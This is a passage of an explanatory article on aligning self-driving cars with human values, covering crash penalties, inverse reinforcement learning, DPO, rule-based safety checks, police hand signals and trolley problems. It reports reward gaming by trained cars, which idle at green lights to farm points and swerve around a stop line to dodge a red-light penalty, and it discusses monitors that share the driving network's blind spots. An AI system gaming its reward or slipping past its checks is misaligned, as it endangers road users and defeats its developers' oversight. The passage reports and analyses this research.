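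The threshold shows which risks are worth taking under the formula. With a penalty of 100 points, the car gains on average from any manoeuvre that earns an extra kilometre's worth of points with less than a 1% chance of a crash. The threshold does not predict how often a trained car will crash, because the car still loses points for each crash and may learn to avoid nearly all of them.

Developers have a practical reason to penalise crashes lightly. A car that can't yet drive will crash whenever it tries, so a heavy penalty teaches it to stay still. *DriveMind* (2025) describes an extreme case in which the reward function only penalised collisions, and the cars learned to drive at close to zero speed. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves, or starting with a policy that can already drive. The second option has become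 common, and the starting policy is usually a network trained by imitation.

A single crash penalty also ignores severity. Abouelazm and colleagues found that the simplest formulas deduct as many points for a low-speed bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some formulas increase the penalty with the square of the car's speed, which is easier to measure than injury. The researchers found no formulas that used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, although it already defines a dangerous gap.

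Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that nobody has to make up a conversion rate between comfort points and safety points. US transport officials already did this for deaths in 2020, when they valued preventing one at $11.6 million. If a kilometre of travel is worth $1 to a passenger, then counting only travel and deaths, driving would be worthwhile at up to one death per 11.6 million km. Someone would still have to price other outcomes, such as a passenger's fear or a cyclist's lost time.

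### What later reward functions changed

Proxies are still common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists speed control and distance from the lane centre among the most frequently used reward terms, along with collision penalties.

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained cars with the reward function of an earlier system, Roach, which gives points at every moment for having the right speed, position and direction. The right speed at a red light is zero, so a car waiting there collects points continuously. Some cars learned to stay put when the light turned green, because it would soon be red again. Most eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed down when approaching green lights, apparently to catch the next red.

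Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with one source of points, the percentage of the route that the car completes. A collision ends the run, and lesser faults such as speeding reduce the points the car earns at that moment. Because a route is worth 100 points at most, the car can't collect more by waiting. The resulting policy scored 64 out of 100 on simulated city routes, 42 more than Roach. Most of the advantage came from training on more data. In smaller training runs the best results were 38 and 34, but the new reward function kept working when the researchers trained on 30 times as much data as earlier projects had used.

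This reward function still fails the first of Knox and colleagues' tests. A collision subtracts 1 point and ends the run, so a car that crashes halfway scores 49, while a parked car scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the penalty small so that, early in training, cars would not lose points for starting to drive. The formula strongly discourages crashes for a car that can finish the route, because it would lose the remaining points, but it does not encourage a car that is too dangerous to drive to stay parked. The reward function in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) has a similar problem. It gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for each collision without ending the run, so a car that hits something once and then reaches the goal still scores 0.25.

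*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) uses a stricter design. It scores driving in segments of 3.2 seconds. If the car collides with something or leaves the road by more than half a metre, the whole segment scores −5, however much progress the car made. A segment with a crash therefore always scores lower than one in which the car stands safely still. The accepted crash rate still depends on the size of the 5-point penalty relative to the points for progress.

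A formula can also have a loophole in how it measures an offence. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, by self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive all the moving cars in a simulator. A car lost points for crossing the stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Some cars learned to swerve into the oncoming lane, drive around the line and enter the junction on red without losing points. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others resulted from a difference between their rule and the benchmark's.

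The same cars ignored stop signs because their map used one symbol for stop signs and yield signs. Yield signs are much more common in Tartu, so the researchers didn't penalise crossing the line and expected the cars to learn to give way by themselves. In 63 tests in which two cars were about to meet at a junction or roundabout, none collided, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way to the one behind the line. Hiding the lines from the cars changed the outcome of only one test. The cars had learned to avoid each other but not who has priority, because priority didn't affect their score.

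Sisask and colleagues also gave each simulated car its own randomly chosen penalties, to create a mix of cautious and reckless drivers. Cars with a collision penalty in the lowest tenth of the range were involved in 49% of the collisions between vehicles. This supports the indifference test's premise that a crash penalty affects how much risk a trained car takes.

Hand-written rewards can nevertheless produce very safe driving in simulation. Cars in Gigaflow, a self-play system that Sisask and colleagues were trying to reproduce, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents of hitting something or leaving the road. They also ran very few red lights. Sisask and colleagues believe their own red-light rule is much like Gigaflow's, and they can't fully explain why their results differ. They propose to penalise driving through a junction on red, wherever the car crosses the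 line. They haven't found a general way to calculate whether a car has given way, so they suggest learning this from people instead.

### Working back from driving to values

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with human driving and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The developer usually chooses a list of features, such as speed, distance from obstacles and smoothness, and the method finds a weight for each. A common version assumes that people tend to pick better trajectories but don't always pick the best. If $f(\tau_i)$ lists the features of trajectory $i$ and $w$ lists the weights, the probability that a driver chooses it is:

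$$P(\tau_i) = \frac{e^{\,w \cdot f(\tau_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\,w \cdot f(\tau_j)}}$$

The method picks the weights that make the drivers' actual choices most probable.

Gabriel's objection to revealed preferences applies here too, because many reward functions fit the same driving. Suppose a driver waits 40 seconds behind a stopped van without crossing the centre line, but on another day crosses because she can see that the wait would be 90 seconds. If each second of delay loses 1 point, her penalty for crossing could be anything between 40 and 90. Multiplying every number by ten would lead to the same choices. A reward function that scores every trajectory zero also fits, because it makes every choice equally good. The probability formula rules out the all-zero function, which would make her actual choices no more likely than the alternatives. But the formula can only weigh the features on the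 developer's list. If a police car was behind her on the first day, she may not care about the line at all, and a car that had learned from her to avoid crossing it would drive differently from her on an empty street.

*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) applies the method to small vehicles that travel in pairs. The researchers took 900 moments from drives by ten pairs of people. For each moment, the planner generated the trajectories it could have chosen, and the researchers fitted the weights to rank the driver's choice highly. For pairs left out of the fitting, the driver's choice scored 0.898 on average, where 1 is the top rank and 0.5 is chance. The weights therefore captured something these drivers had in common.

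People in the recordings were almost always moving at a steady speed, so the researchers deliberately included slow moments. Without them, the fit would not have penalized standing still. Judging single moments also missed effects that build up over time, such as two vehicles repeatedly swapping sides. The researchers therefore changed several weights afterwards, so the final values came partly from the drivers and partly from the engineers.

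### Judging between two trajectories

Most people would struggle to say how many points a late lane change should cost. They can more easily watch two lane changes and say which is better. Preference learning trains on such judgements. The usual probability model is the formula above with only two trajectories to choose from. If $r$ is the reward that the model assigns to a trajectory, the probability that a judge prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is:

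$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The probability is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if they differ by 1, and 95% if they differ by 3. Developers can fit a reward model to thousands of judgements this way and then use it for reinforcement learning.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which comes from work on language models, skips the separate reward model. It starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the network as imitation learning left it. Suppose the aim is to earn as much reward as possible without moving far from that policy, with a number $\beta$ setting the cost of moving away. The best policy $\pi$ then multiplies the reference probability of each trajectory by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Turning this round gives the reward in terms of the two policies:

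$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + c$$

The constant $c$ is the same for every trajectory $y$ in a given scene, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting this into the probability model gives a loss that needs only the probabilities from the two networks. With $y^w$ for the preferred trajectory and $y^l$ for the rejected one, it is:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l)}\right)$$

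At the start of training the two policies are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred trajectory and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller change to the policy gives the same loss, so the car stays closer to the driving it first learned.

### Paths that look human but aren't safe

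*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons because the imitation learning loss doesn't measure safety. In an emergency stop, the loss is the same whether the car stops a metre late or a metre early.

Their network chooses among 8,192 trajectories taken from human driving. In each scene, every trajectory gets one score for closeness to what the driver did and another for safety, from a simulator:

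$$\text{score} = \text{no collision} \times \text{on the road} \times \frac{5\,\text{progress} + 5\,\text{time to collision} + 2\,\text{comfort}}{12}$$

"No collision" covers only collisions that are the car's fault, and "time to collision" rewards avoiding near misses. Because those first two terms multiply the rest, a trajectory that scores zero on either gets no credit for progress or comfort.

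The network first learns to favour trajectories that do well on both scores. DPO then refines it with pairs of trajectories. The preferred one has the best combined score among 1,024 that the network proposes. For the rejected one, Shang and colleagues pick the trajectory closest to the human path among those with a safety score below 0.3, so the network learns to tell a good trajectory from a dangerous one that resembles human driving. This raised the total by 1.2 points, compared with 0.5 when they rejected the trajectory with the worst combined score.

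| Training | Total score | No at-fault collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving only | 82.5 | 97.6 | 77.5 |
| Safety score only | 87.2 | 95.3 | 85.9 |
| Both | 88.8 | 97.9 | 84.0 |
| Both, then DPO | 90.0 | 98.5 | 84.3 |
| Human drivers themselves | 94.8 | 100.0 | 87.5 |

The network that learned only from the safety score made the most progress of the four and had the most collisions. Human driving evidently includes some caution that the score doesn't capture, and learning from both worked better than learning from either alone.

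However, the test used the same formula as the training, so a high score partly shows that the network learned the formula. The formula has no term for traffic lights, though a later version of the benchmark added one. In this test the car plans once for the next four seconds, and the other traffic doesn't react to it. On a second benchmark, with simulated traffic that does react, the car reached its destination in time and without a violation on only 31% of routes. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed composite score can't capture every risk.

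*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence, because its judgements come from people supervising production cars on real roads. The researchers collected 11,162 occasions in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai when a driver or safety tester took over from the system. A takeover is a kind of comparison, since the person has rejected what the car was doing in favour of something else. But it is unreliable, because people sometimes take over too late or when the car's plan was fine. A network that simply copied the recordings could learn to react late.

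Ren and colleagues therefore built alternatives for the seconds before each takeover. Some moved the driver's correction earlier, in steps of half a second, and others were variations on the car's own plans. A second network learned to score them, partly by matching recorded driving and partly by giving low scores to what the car did in the six seconds before a takeover. If an alternative scored clearly higher than the recorded path, it became the new training example. In tests on detailed reconstructions of real scenes, the success rate rose from 70.87% to 81.60%, compared with 75.30% for a network that copied the recordings directly. But the scoring network counts every takeover against the car, even needless ones, so a nervous supervisor can still make the car drive more timidly. More than a third of the takeovers were about navigation, such as a missed turn, and probably reveal little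 about anyone's values.

### Who compares, and what comparisons leave out

In Ren and colleagues' data, the person behind the wheel judges the car's driving by taking over, which a cyclist whom the car passes too closely can't do. In *DriveDPO*, the comparisons come from a formula, so they miss whatever the formula leaves out. Yang and colleagues also describe systems that learn from passengers' bodily responses or brain signals, which again record only the people inside the car.

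A vision-language model, which can interpret pictures and text, can also make the comparisons. In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), most of them at Waymo, showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro camera images of a scene and 12 possible trajectories drawn on a map. Gemini described the scene, listed the risks and picked the trajectory it judged best. Its preference for that trajectory over the other 11 gave 11 pairs for DPO. They measured the result against human raters, who had scored three trajectories per scene from 0 to 10. The original network scored 7.29, and imitating the raters' favourites raised this to 7.84. Adding DPO raised it to 8.01 with the raters' comparisons and 8.16 with Gemini's.

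The model supplied up to 11 pairs per scene and the raters at most three, so this doesn't show that the model's comparisons reflect people's preferences better than the raters' own. The raters' comparisons also produced trajectories closer to the human favourite, 2.67 m away on average instead of 2.88 m. When Xu and colleagues used the model to choose among the original network's trajectories without further training, its choices scored only 1% higher than the network's own. Their results suggest that many comparisons from a model can be more useful than a few from raters, at least once the network has been trained to imitate driving that people rated highly.

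One of Xu and colleagues' examples shows why it matters who is asked. A jaywalking pedestrian has nearly finished crossing, and the refined network moves on sooner than the more cautious original. They call this more efficient and human-like. It resembles the Waymo behaviour that displeased the pedestrian at the crosswalk, but a rater looking at a map may well approve of it.

Pooling the answers can hide such conflicts. If 60 drivers prefer a car that squeezes past a cyclist and 40 cyclists prefer one that waits, the model learns a 60% preference for squeezing past, which doesn't show that the people who disagreed were the ones at risk.

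The probability model also uses how consistently people choose one trajectory over another to estimate how much better it is. If every rater prefers a smooth stop to a jerky one and avoiding a cyclist to hitting one, the two comparisons produce equally consistent answers. A developer who wants the second difference to count for more has to add that weight separately, as Shang and colleagues did by multiplying the whole score by a collision factor.

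Yang and colleagues point out that developers learn little from comparing pairs of trajectories unless the pairs involve a real trade-off. Comparing a sensible path with one that hits a wall doesn't help a car decide how long to wait behind a van. Rare risks are even harder to show. Two trajectories can both end safely although one had a slightly higher chance of a crash, and a rater who sees a few seconds of each can't notice the difference. To learn an acceptable crash rate from comparisons, developers would have to ask raters about gambles, such as whether arriving ten minutes earlier is worth an extra one-in-a-million chance of a collision.

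Knox and colleagues recommend running their tests on learned reward functions as well, because there is no other apparent way to check one without already knowing the right answer. A developer can calculate the scores a fitted reward model gives to a parked car, a completed trip and a crash. DPO makes this harder because it produces no separate reward function, so the developer can examine only the probabilities the network assigns to different trajectories.

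## What written and learned values can each guarantee, and how they are combined

A developer can check whether a reward function scores crashing higher than staying parked, but this check doesn't show how a network trained on that function will drive. A written rule offers a firmer guarantee, because the car will obey it everywhere as long as the planner enforces it and the sensors are right. But the guarantee covers only what somebody thought to write, and supporters of learning believe that written rules leave out much of what people want from a driver.

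### The case for learning

The case for learning values rests on three premises: people can't write down a complete description of good driving, human driving contains the values missing from the written description, and a network with enough data will learn them.

Elluswamy argued for the first premise in an October 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. Braking too early for an obstacle makes the trip slow, braking too late makes it uncomfortable, and the best moment depends on the speed and the situation. He said Tesla used to write such choices in code and found that "codifying human values is really difficult". He also showed a car that recognised that some geese weren't crossing and reversed to go around them. Fortune (2025) gives a similar rationale for Wayve, a British company that designed its end-to-end system to cope with situations that rules might not cover.

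A partial description of driving can still be useful to a developer. In *When Engineering Meets Economics*, Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser sort driving tasks by whether anyone can specify the right behaviour in advance and whether anyone can measure the result, two questions that economists ask about hired agents. Developers can specify how to park or how to stop at a stop sign, so written rules suit these tasks. Merging is hard to specify, but its results are easy to judge, so it suits training on outcomes. Supporters of learning can reply that even the simplest tasks have exceptions. For example, the paper's entry for a red light amounts to stopping the car if the light is red, which doesn't account for an ambulance behind the car or a police officer in front of it.

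The second premise faces Gabriel's objection that people's choices show what they do, which may not be what they ought to do. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, extend this objection to filtered data. To train only on data from good drivers, a developer needs a standard of good driving, and learning that standard from the same data would be circular. Asking experts doesn't solve the problem either, because research has found that professional ethicists' judgements are as open to bias as other people's.

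*Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) illustrates the problem with a simulated shopper. A trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the shopper, who loses 100 if caught stealing it. Buying gains 30, while stealing gains 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught, so stealing is the better choice whenever that chance is below 30%. A system that infers values from this shopper's behaviour will learn to shoplift. Similarly, a driver may stop in bus lanes because fines are rare, and a network that copies her will learn a habit that reflects how strictly the city enforces the rule.

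Developers can answer that they do apply their own standards when they choose whose driving to copy. They can also point out that written law has a similar gap, since a rule isn't right just because a legislature passed it. But voters can remove legislators, while they can't remove the people who grade a company's videos.

Kim and colleagues also question the third premise, that enough data will transfer the values. They cite an old argument against networks that learn only by association. Anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary, but a network that learned the first from examples may not be able to represent the second. A driving network might likewise learn to give way to cars from one side without learning that cars on the other side should give way to it. Elluswamy's counterevidence includes a video of a car ahead of a Tesla that spins, hits a barrier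 and bounces back towards the Tesla's lane. The Tesla braked at about 4 m/s² before the other car reached the barrier. This suggests that its network had learned to do more than react to obstacles already in its way, though one success can't show how often the network fails in other situations.

### The case for writing values down

Supporters of written rules argue that people can inspect, correct and publicly debate the rules, and that they still apply in situations missing from the training data.

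Arnold and colleagues connect inspection with accountability. People judge an action partly by its reasons and by what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Suppose a car stops short of a junction. It may be keeping the junction clear or copying the car beside it, and it will do the same when alone only in the first case. An engineer can read the reason in a written rule, but with a network has to change the scene and rerun the network, one case at a time.

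Someone who understands each of 200 readable rules may still not foresee how they combine. But readable rules make it easier to locate a fault. If the car detected a red light and its rules required a stop, but it drove through anyway, the engineer knows to look for the fault in a later step.

A rule is easiest to correct when it is separate from the rest of the system. Tesla, for example, ended the rolling stops written into its software by disabling one function, whereas retraining a network can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. But hand-built parts become hard to maintain as they accumulate. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the industry's early systems, which had a separate module for each task, as "modular spaghetti". Waymo now uses fewer and larger models, and prefers to learn from data what is relevant instead of relying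 on "brittle human priors". This is a stronger argument against building every part of a driving system by hand than against written traffic law, which Waymo still uses to check its cars' plans.

Writing values down as readable rules gives a regulator something specific to ask for, such as the conditions in Tesla's rolling-stop rule. A company can still keep those rules secret, so writing them down doesn't by itself start a public debate.

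A written rule against entering a junction on red applies even in a city that no training car has visited, but it also applies where the rule's writers forgot an exception. Di and colleagues list predictability as the strength of rule-based control and novel situations as its weakness. Defenders of written rules can accept that weakness for rules that protect life, because a wrongly granted exception usually does more harm than an unnecessary stop.

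### A police officer at a red light

A car is waiting at a red light when a police officer waves it through. Traffic law generally gives the officer's signal priority over the light. If the written rule has no exception for officers, the car stays at the line and blocks the junction the officer is trying to clear.

A written rule can include an exception in one clause, such as "stop at a red light unless an officer signals you to proceed". To apply it, the car has to recognise an officer, work out whether the signal is meant for it, and tell "come on" from "stay there". Nobody can write down what every such gesture looks like, so the rule depends on a network that has learned to recognise them.

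A network trained on human driving has almost the opposite problem. It can learn an officer's gestures from examples, but in nearly all its recordings drivers stop at red lights. When an officer waves traffic through a red light, the cars ahead usually go too. The network may therefore learn to follow other cars through red lights, even when no officer is there.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what a car should do if it loses sight of the person directing traffic, or if that person isn't a police officer. A written policy can treat signals to stop and signals to go differently. The car could stop for anyone who holds up a hand, but enter on red only for someone it recognises with high confidence as an officer, because stopping wrongly delays the car by a few seconds, while going wrongly can cause a crash. Human drivers may draw the same distinction, but a developer would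 have to test whether a network trained on their driving had learned it. One drawback of the policy is that when a passer-by directs traffic around a crash, the car would stay put while other drivers followed his signals.

Waymo has worked on the problem for years. Digital Trends described an early demonstration in Tempe, Arizona, where a test car followed an officer's hand signals at a junction with no working lights, so no light contradicted the officer. A police official told the Police Executive Research Forum, a US policing organisation, about a harder case in San Francisco, where a Waymo stopped for a motorcycle officer who was holding traffic for a motorcade, then drove around him into the motorcade's lane.

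In November 2026, Waymo issued a recall over how its robotaxis behave at junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that it covered all 4,488 vehicles, after robotaxis failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a lower count of 3,871 and a report that Waymo had already deployed a fix. The reports don't establish whether the cars misread the signals or gave them too little weight.

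Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a Waymo that tried, earlier that month, to get past a "traffic break", in which patrol cars hold back traffic so that crews can clear a motorway. Hogan recalls that he didn't know what a traffic break was when he first met one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol cars. Supporters of learning want a network to acquire that kind of common sense. A developer could also write a rule against passing a patrol car that is blocking the road, but only after thinking of the situation.

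The officer case calls for both methods, as does most automated driving. A written rule about red lights needs a network that can recognise them, and people still have to choose the recordings or write the score for a learned policy. The two approaches therefore differ in how much of the car's values people can read, and few systems are entirely written or entirely learned.

### Rules in the training score

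Developers can write rules into the score that a network trains on, as Shang and colleagues did when they gave no credit to trajectories that left the road. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a commercial version. The company trains its driving network in simulation by reinforcement learning, and a second system called the Critic checks the driving for traffic violations, rough turns and uncomfortable braking. Waymo's model also produces an explicit description of the objects and the road, which provides definite facts to check during training. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) also brings symbolic traffic rules into training, for models that connect images and language with driving actions.

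Rules used this way take no computing time on the road, and the car can learn to comply smoothly, for example by slowing well before a red light. But the network has only learned to favour compliance, so it isn't guaranteed to comply every time. It will also learn to exploit any loophole in the score, as the simulated cars did when they drove around the stop line. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driving system risks "grading its own homework". Yet Waymo builds the Critic and the driving system from the same underlying model, so they may share some errors.

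### HAVA: fixed rules and learned manners

*HAVA* (Hybrid Approach to Value Alignment), by Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, combines written rules on safety and law with a separate model that learns social norms from driving data. The rules determine which actions the car may take in each situation. Training encourages the car to choose permitted actions that also follow the social norms. If there are none, the car must follow the rules and break the norms.

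At each step, the car chooses an action, such as a speed. If the rules forbid it, the simulator carries out the closest permitted action instead. The method then measures the distance $d$ from the car's choice to the nearest action that satisfies each set of norms, and turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{alignment} = \max\left(\frac{\tau-d}{\tau},\,0\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the distance at which the score reaches zero. The lower of the two scores, $\delta_t$, sets a ceiling on the car's reputation, $w$:

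$$w_{t+1} = \min\big(w_t + \alpha(e^{w_t}-1) + 0.001,\; \delta_t\big)$$

A violation lowers the reputation at once. Good behaviour restores it gradually, and most slowly when it is near zero. The number $\alpha$ controls how fast the car is forgiven. The reputation then weights the reward $r$ that the car gets for its task:

$$r' = \begin{cases} w\,r & \text{if } r \ge 0 \\ (2-w)\,r & \text{if } r < 0 \end{cases}$$

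In the driving experiment, $\tau$ was 1 km/h. If a car with a full reputation goes 0.4 km/h above the learned range of speeds, its reputation falls to 0.6. A 20-point reward then shrinks to 12, and a 1-point penalty grows to 1.4. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, four good actions restore its reputation. If the car is 1 km/h or more outside the range, its reputation falls to zero and takes 45 good actions to recover.

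Varys and colleagues use an agent that crosses a grid to a goal worth 100 points to show why the speed of forgiveness matters. Under a social norm, the agent should keep off the lawn. If its reputation recovers in four steps, cutting across the lawn scores 86 and going around scores 67, because the agent has regained its reputation by the time it reaches the goal. If recovery takes five steps, the same shortcut scores only 15. A less offensive shortcut still beats going around until recovery takes nine steps. Going around scores 67 however long recovery takes, so a designer can slow recovery until going around scores highest.

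In the driving experiment, a car had to cross a busy junction in the SUMO simulator and earned more reward at higher speeds. The written rules set a 50 km/h speed limit and covered priority at the junction and safe speeds around other vehicles. The learned norms covered how quickly drivers usually speed up and slow down.

| Driver | Time to cross | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 21.7 to 22.5 s | Sometimes exceed the limit, but stop for the vehicle with priority |
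| Written rules only | about 15 s | Obeys the rules, but accelerates abruptly to avoid having to wait |
| Learned norms only | about 16 s | Accelerates and speeds as people do, then crosses without giving way |
| HAVA, with both | about 22.5 s | Obeys the rules and waits about as long as people do |

HAVA produced this result only when the car's reputation recovered slowly. When the car could recover its reputation in 15 actions or fewer, it crossed in about 20 seconds, faster than any of the simulated people. With recovery over 45 actions, its driving was not statistically distinguishable from theirs.

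The simulator's own driver model generated the "people", with varied top speeds and accelerations, so the experiment shows that HAVA can match a given pattern of driving but reveals little about real drivers' manners. The comparison also put the car with learned norms only at a disadvantage, because Varys and colleagues switched off its safety rules and crash detection and included no crash penalty in its reward. They attribute its failure to treating all norms as equally important, so that giving way mattered no more than accelerating gently. The result supports ranking the norms, though a crash penalty might also have kept the car from pulling out. The behaviour of the car with written rules only is stronger evidence for combining written rules with learned norms, because it found a legal way to drive that the simulated people didn't use.

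HAVA can't separate good manners from bad ones if both are legal, so the car may adopt any lawful behaviour in the data, including that of a driver who bullies others within the rules. Kim and colleagues raise a related objection to placing written limits around learned values. If the car learns norms inside those limits, it still takes what people do as a guide to what it ought to do. They would use learning only to supply facts, which the developer then uses to test a plan against separately justified principles. HAVA's defenders could answer that custom is a good guide to acceleration, because the driver behind expects the car to pull away at a normal rate.

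The fixed order causes trouble in the police-officer case. If the written rules have no exception for officers, the car stays at the red light even if every driver in its data obeyed the officer. To fix this, someone has to change the rules.

### Checking a network's plan on the road

HAVA's written rules can replace an action during training. A monitor can also check each trajectory that a trained network proposes on the road. If a trajectory fails the check, the car needs another one, such as the network's second choice or a controlled stop.

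Waymo's driverless cars have a layer like this, which checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The checks depend on an explicit description of objects and roads, since a rule about red lights can't be applied without identifying which light is red. But Waymo says the layer is itself AI-based, with techniques drawn from reinforcement learning and generative AI, so an outsider couldn't necessarily read it like a rulebook.

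Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the standards he favours also suit Waymo's commercial position, and that the company's experience supports his argument but does not settle it.

NVIDIA sells developers a more traditional kind of check. Its June 2026 account describes deterministic, rule-based functions, such as automatic emergency braking and lane departure warnings, that engineers design to stay within defined limits. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes how the Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs an end-to-end system with a "parallel classical safety stack". The CLA's system assists a human driver, so its use doesn't show that the pairing is enough for a driverless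 car. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a similar pairing for robotaxis, between its Alpamayo driving model and independent safety checks. The functions NVIDIA names mainly prevent collisions and lane departures, and none would make a car let someone merge.

A check adds less safety if it tends to fail at the same times as the network. Suppose a network proposes a dangerous plan once every 10,000 km, and the check misses one such plan in a hundred. If the failures are independent, a dangerous plan gets through once every million kilometres. But if both rely on the same camera, the check may miss nearly all the dangerous plans proposed while low sun blinds that camera. Elluswamy says the extra outputs Tesla uses to trace errors also give "some guarantees" about safety. Since the same network produces these outputs and drives the car, a single mistake could affect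 both.

How well a check works also depends on its rules. If it blocks every trajectory that crosses the stop line on a red light, it will reject a network's correct decision to obey a police officer who waves the car through. A check can also let through plans that it should stop. California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, after reporting that three Waymo cars had driven into closed construction zones. Three months earlier, Waymo had described its checking layer as a "hard backstop". Public accounts don't explain whether the layer failed to recognise the closures or had no suitable rule for them.

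### Language models as advisers

A language model might find an exception that developers failed to program. Manas and colleagues describe a system that looks up the law for each scene. It keeps the law in readable text, so developers can update it without retraining the driving network.

Waymo uses a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, mainly to interpret unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the model can prompt the car to turn around, even if the lane beside the fire is clear and legal to use. Waymo also gives the example of an officer's hand signals at a collision. In its accounts, Waymo doesn't mention the model looking up traffic law. The model only supplies hints, because Waymo finds such models too slow for real-time control and not good enough at judging space.

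Language models can also misread a scene or invent a rule. Thirumalai points out that even the best ones still hallucinate, and that a car on the road can't start over after a mistake. The model's advice guarantees nothing if the driving network can ignore it, but if the advice can override the safety checks, the car could run a red light because the model hallucinated an officer waving it through. A developer could limit that risk by letting the model stop the car without confirmation, but requiring a separate system to confirm that there is an officer before the car enters on red.

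## Unavoidable collisions and the sharing of risk

A safety check can reject a dangerous plan only if the car has a better one. Sometimes every path open to the car ends in a collision, and the paths differ in who gets hurt. People usually compare such cases to the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about a runaway tram.

### A runaway tram and an oncoming truck

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Foot thought we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man. Yet most of us would be appalled if a judge had an innocent man executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages, although the numbers are the same.

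Foot explained the difference between the tram driver and the judge by distinguishing negative duties, such as not injuring people, from positive duties to help them. Negative duties are generally stricter. The tram driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would injure one man to help others.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the choice to a passer-by at a switch, who can either do nothing and let five people die, or turn the trolley and kill one. Foot's explanation seems to forbid turning the trolley, but Thomson thought it permissible. She also thought that a surgeon may not cut up a healthy patient to save five others with his organs. Her "trolley problem" is to explain why the passer-by may act and the surgeon may not. According to *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, she later decided that she had been wrong to reject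 Foot's solution, and every proposed solution remains controversial.

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, describe a driving version of the trolley problem. A heavy truck leaves its lane and heads straight for a self-driving car, and the crash would kill the car's five passengers. The car can avoid the truck by swerving onto the pavement, but it would then kill an elderly pedestrian.

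On Foot's account, the source of the danger matters. Here the truck threatens the passengers, so a car that swerved would be like the judge, injuring one person to rescue five. If the car's own brakes had failed and it were heading for five pedestrians, its position would be closer to the tram driver's.

### Whether anyone has to decide beforehand

The argument for deciding in advance how a car should respond to an unavoidable collision has three premises: such collisions will happen, the car's software will then determine who gets hurt, and people who decide that outcome beforehand need to justify it.

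Goodall defends the first premise with the example of a car waiting at a traffic light, surrounded by other cars, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even with perfect sensors and instant reactions, the car couldn't avoid being hit. This shows that some collisions are unavoidable, but the car in the example has almost no choice about whom to hit. The argument depends on cases in which the car can't avoid a crash but can still steer.

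Crashes that force a choice about whom to save seem to be rare. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) recounts some early crashes. In one, a Tesla drove into a white truck that its sensors had not distinguished from the bright sky. In another, one of Google's cars hit a bus, and the company then promised to make its cars better at predicting what buses do. Both were failures of competence, and a rule about whom to save would not have prevented them.

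The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that a car can face a trolley case. As Keeling (2019) summarises his reasoning in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face such a dilemma, and a car too fast to avoid the crash probably lacks the control to choose. Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* that the car's best emergency stop is always the right response.

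Goodall notes that at motorway speeds a car can often do better by braking and swerving together than by braking alone. In nuTonomy's experiment with limited braking, the order of the rules determined which of two vehicles the car would hit, so a car can have some control even when it can't avoid a crash.

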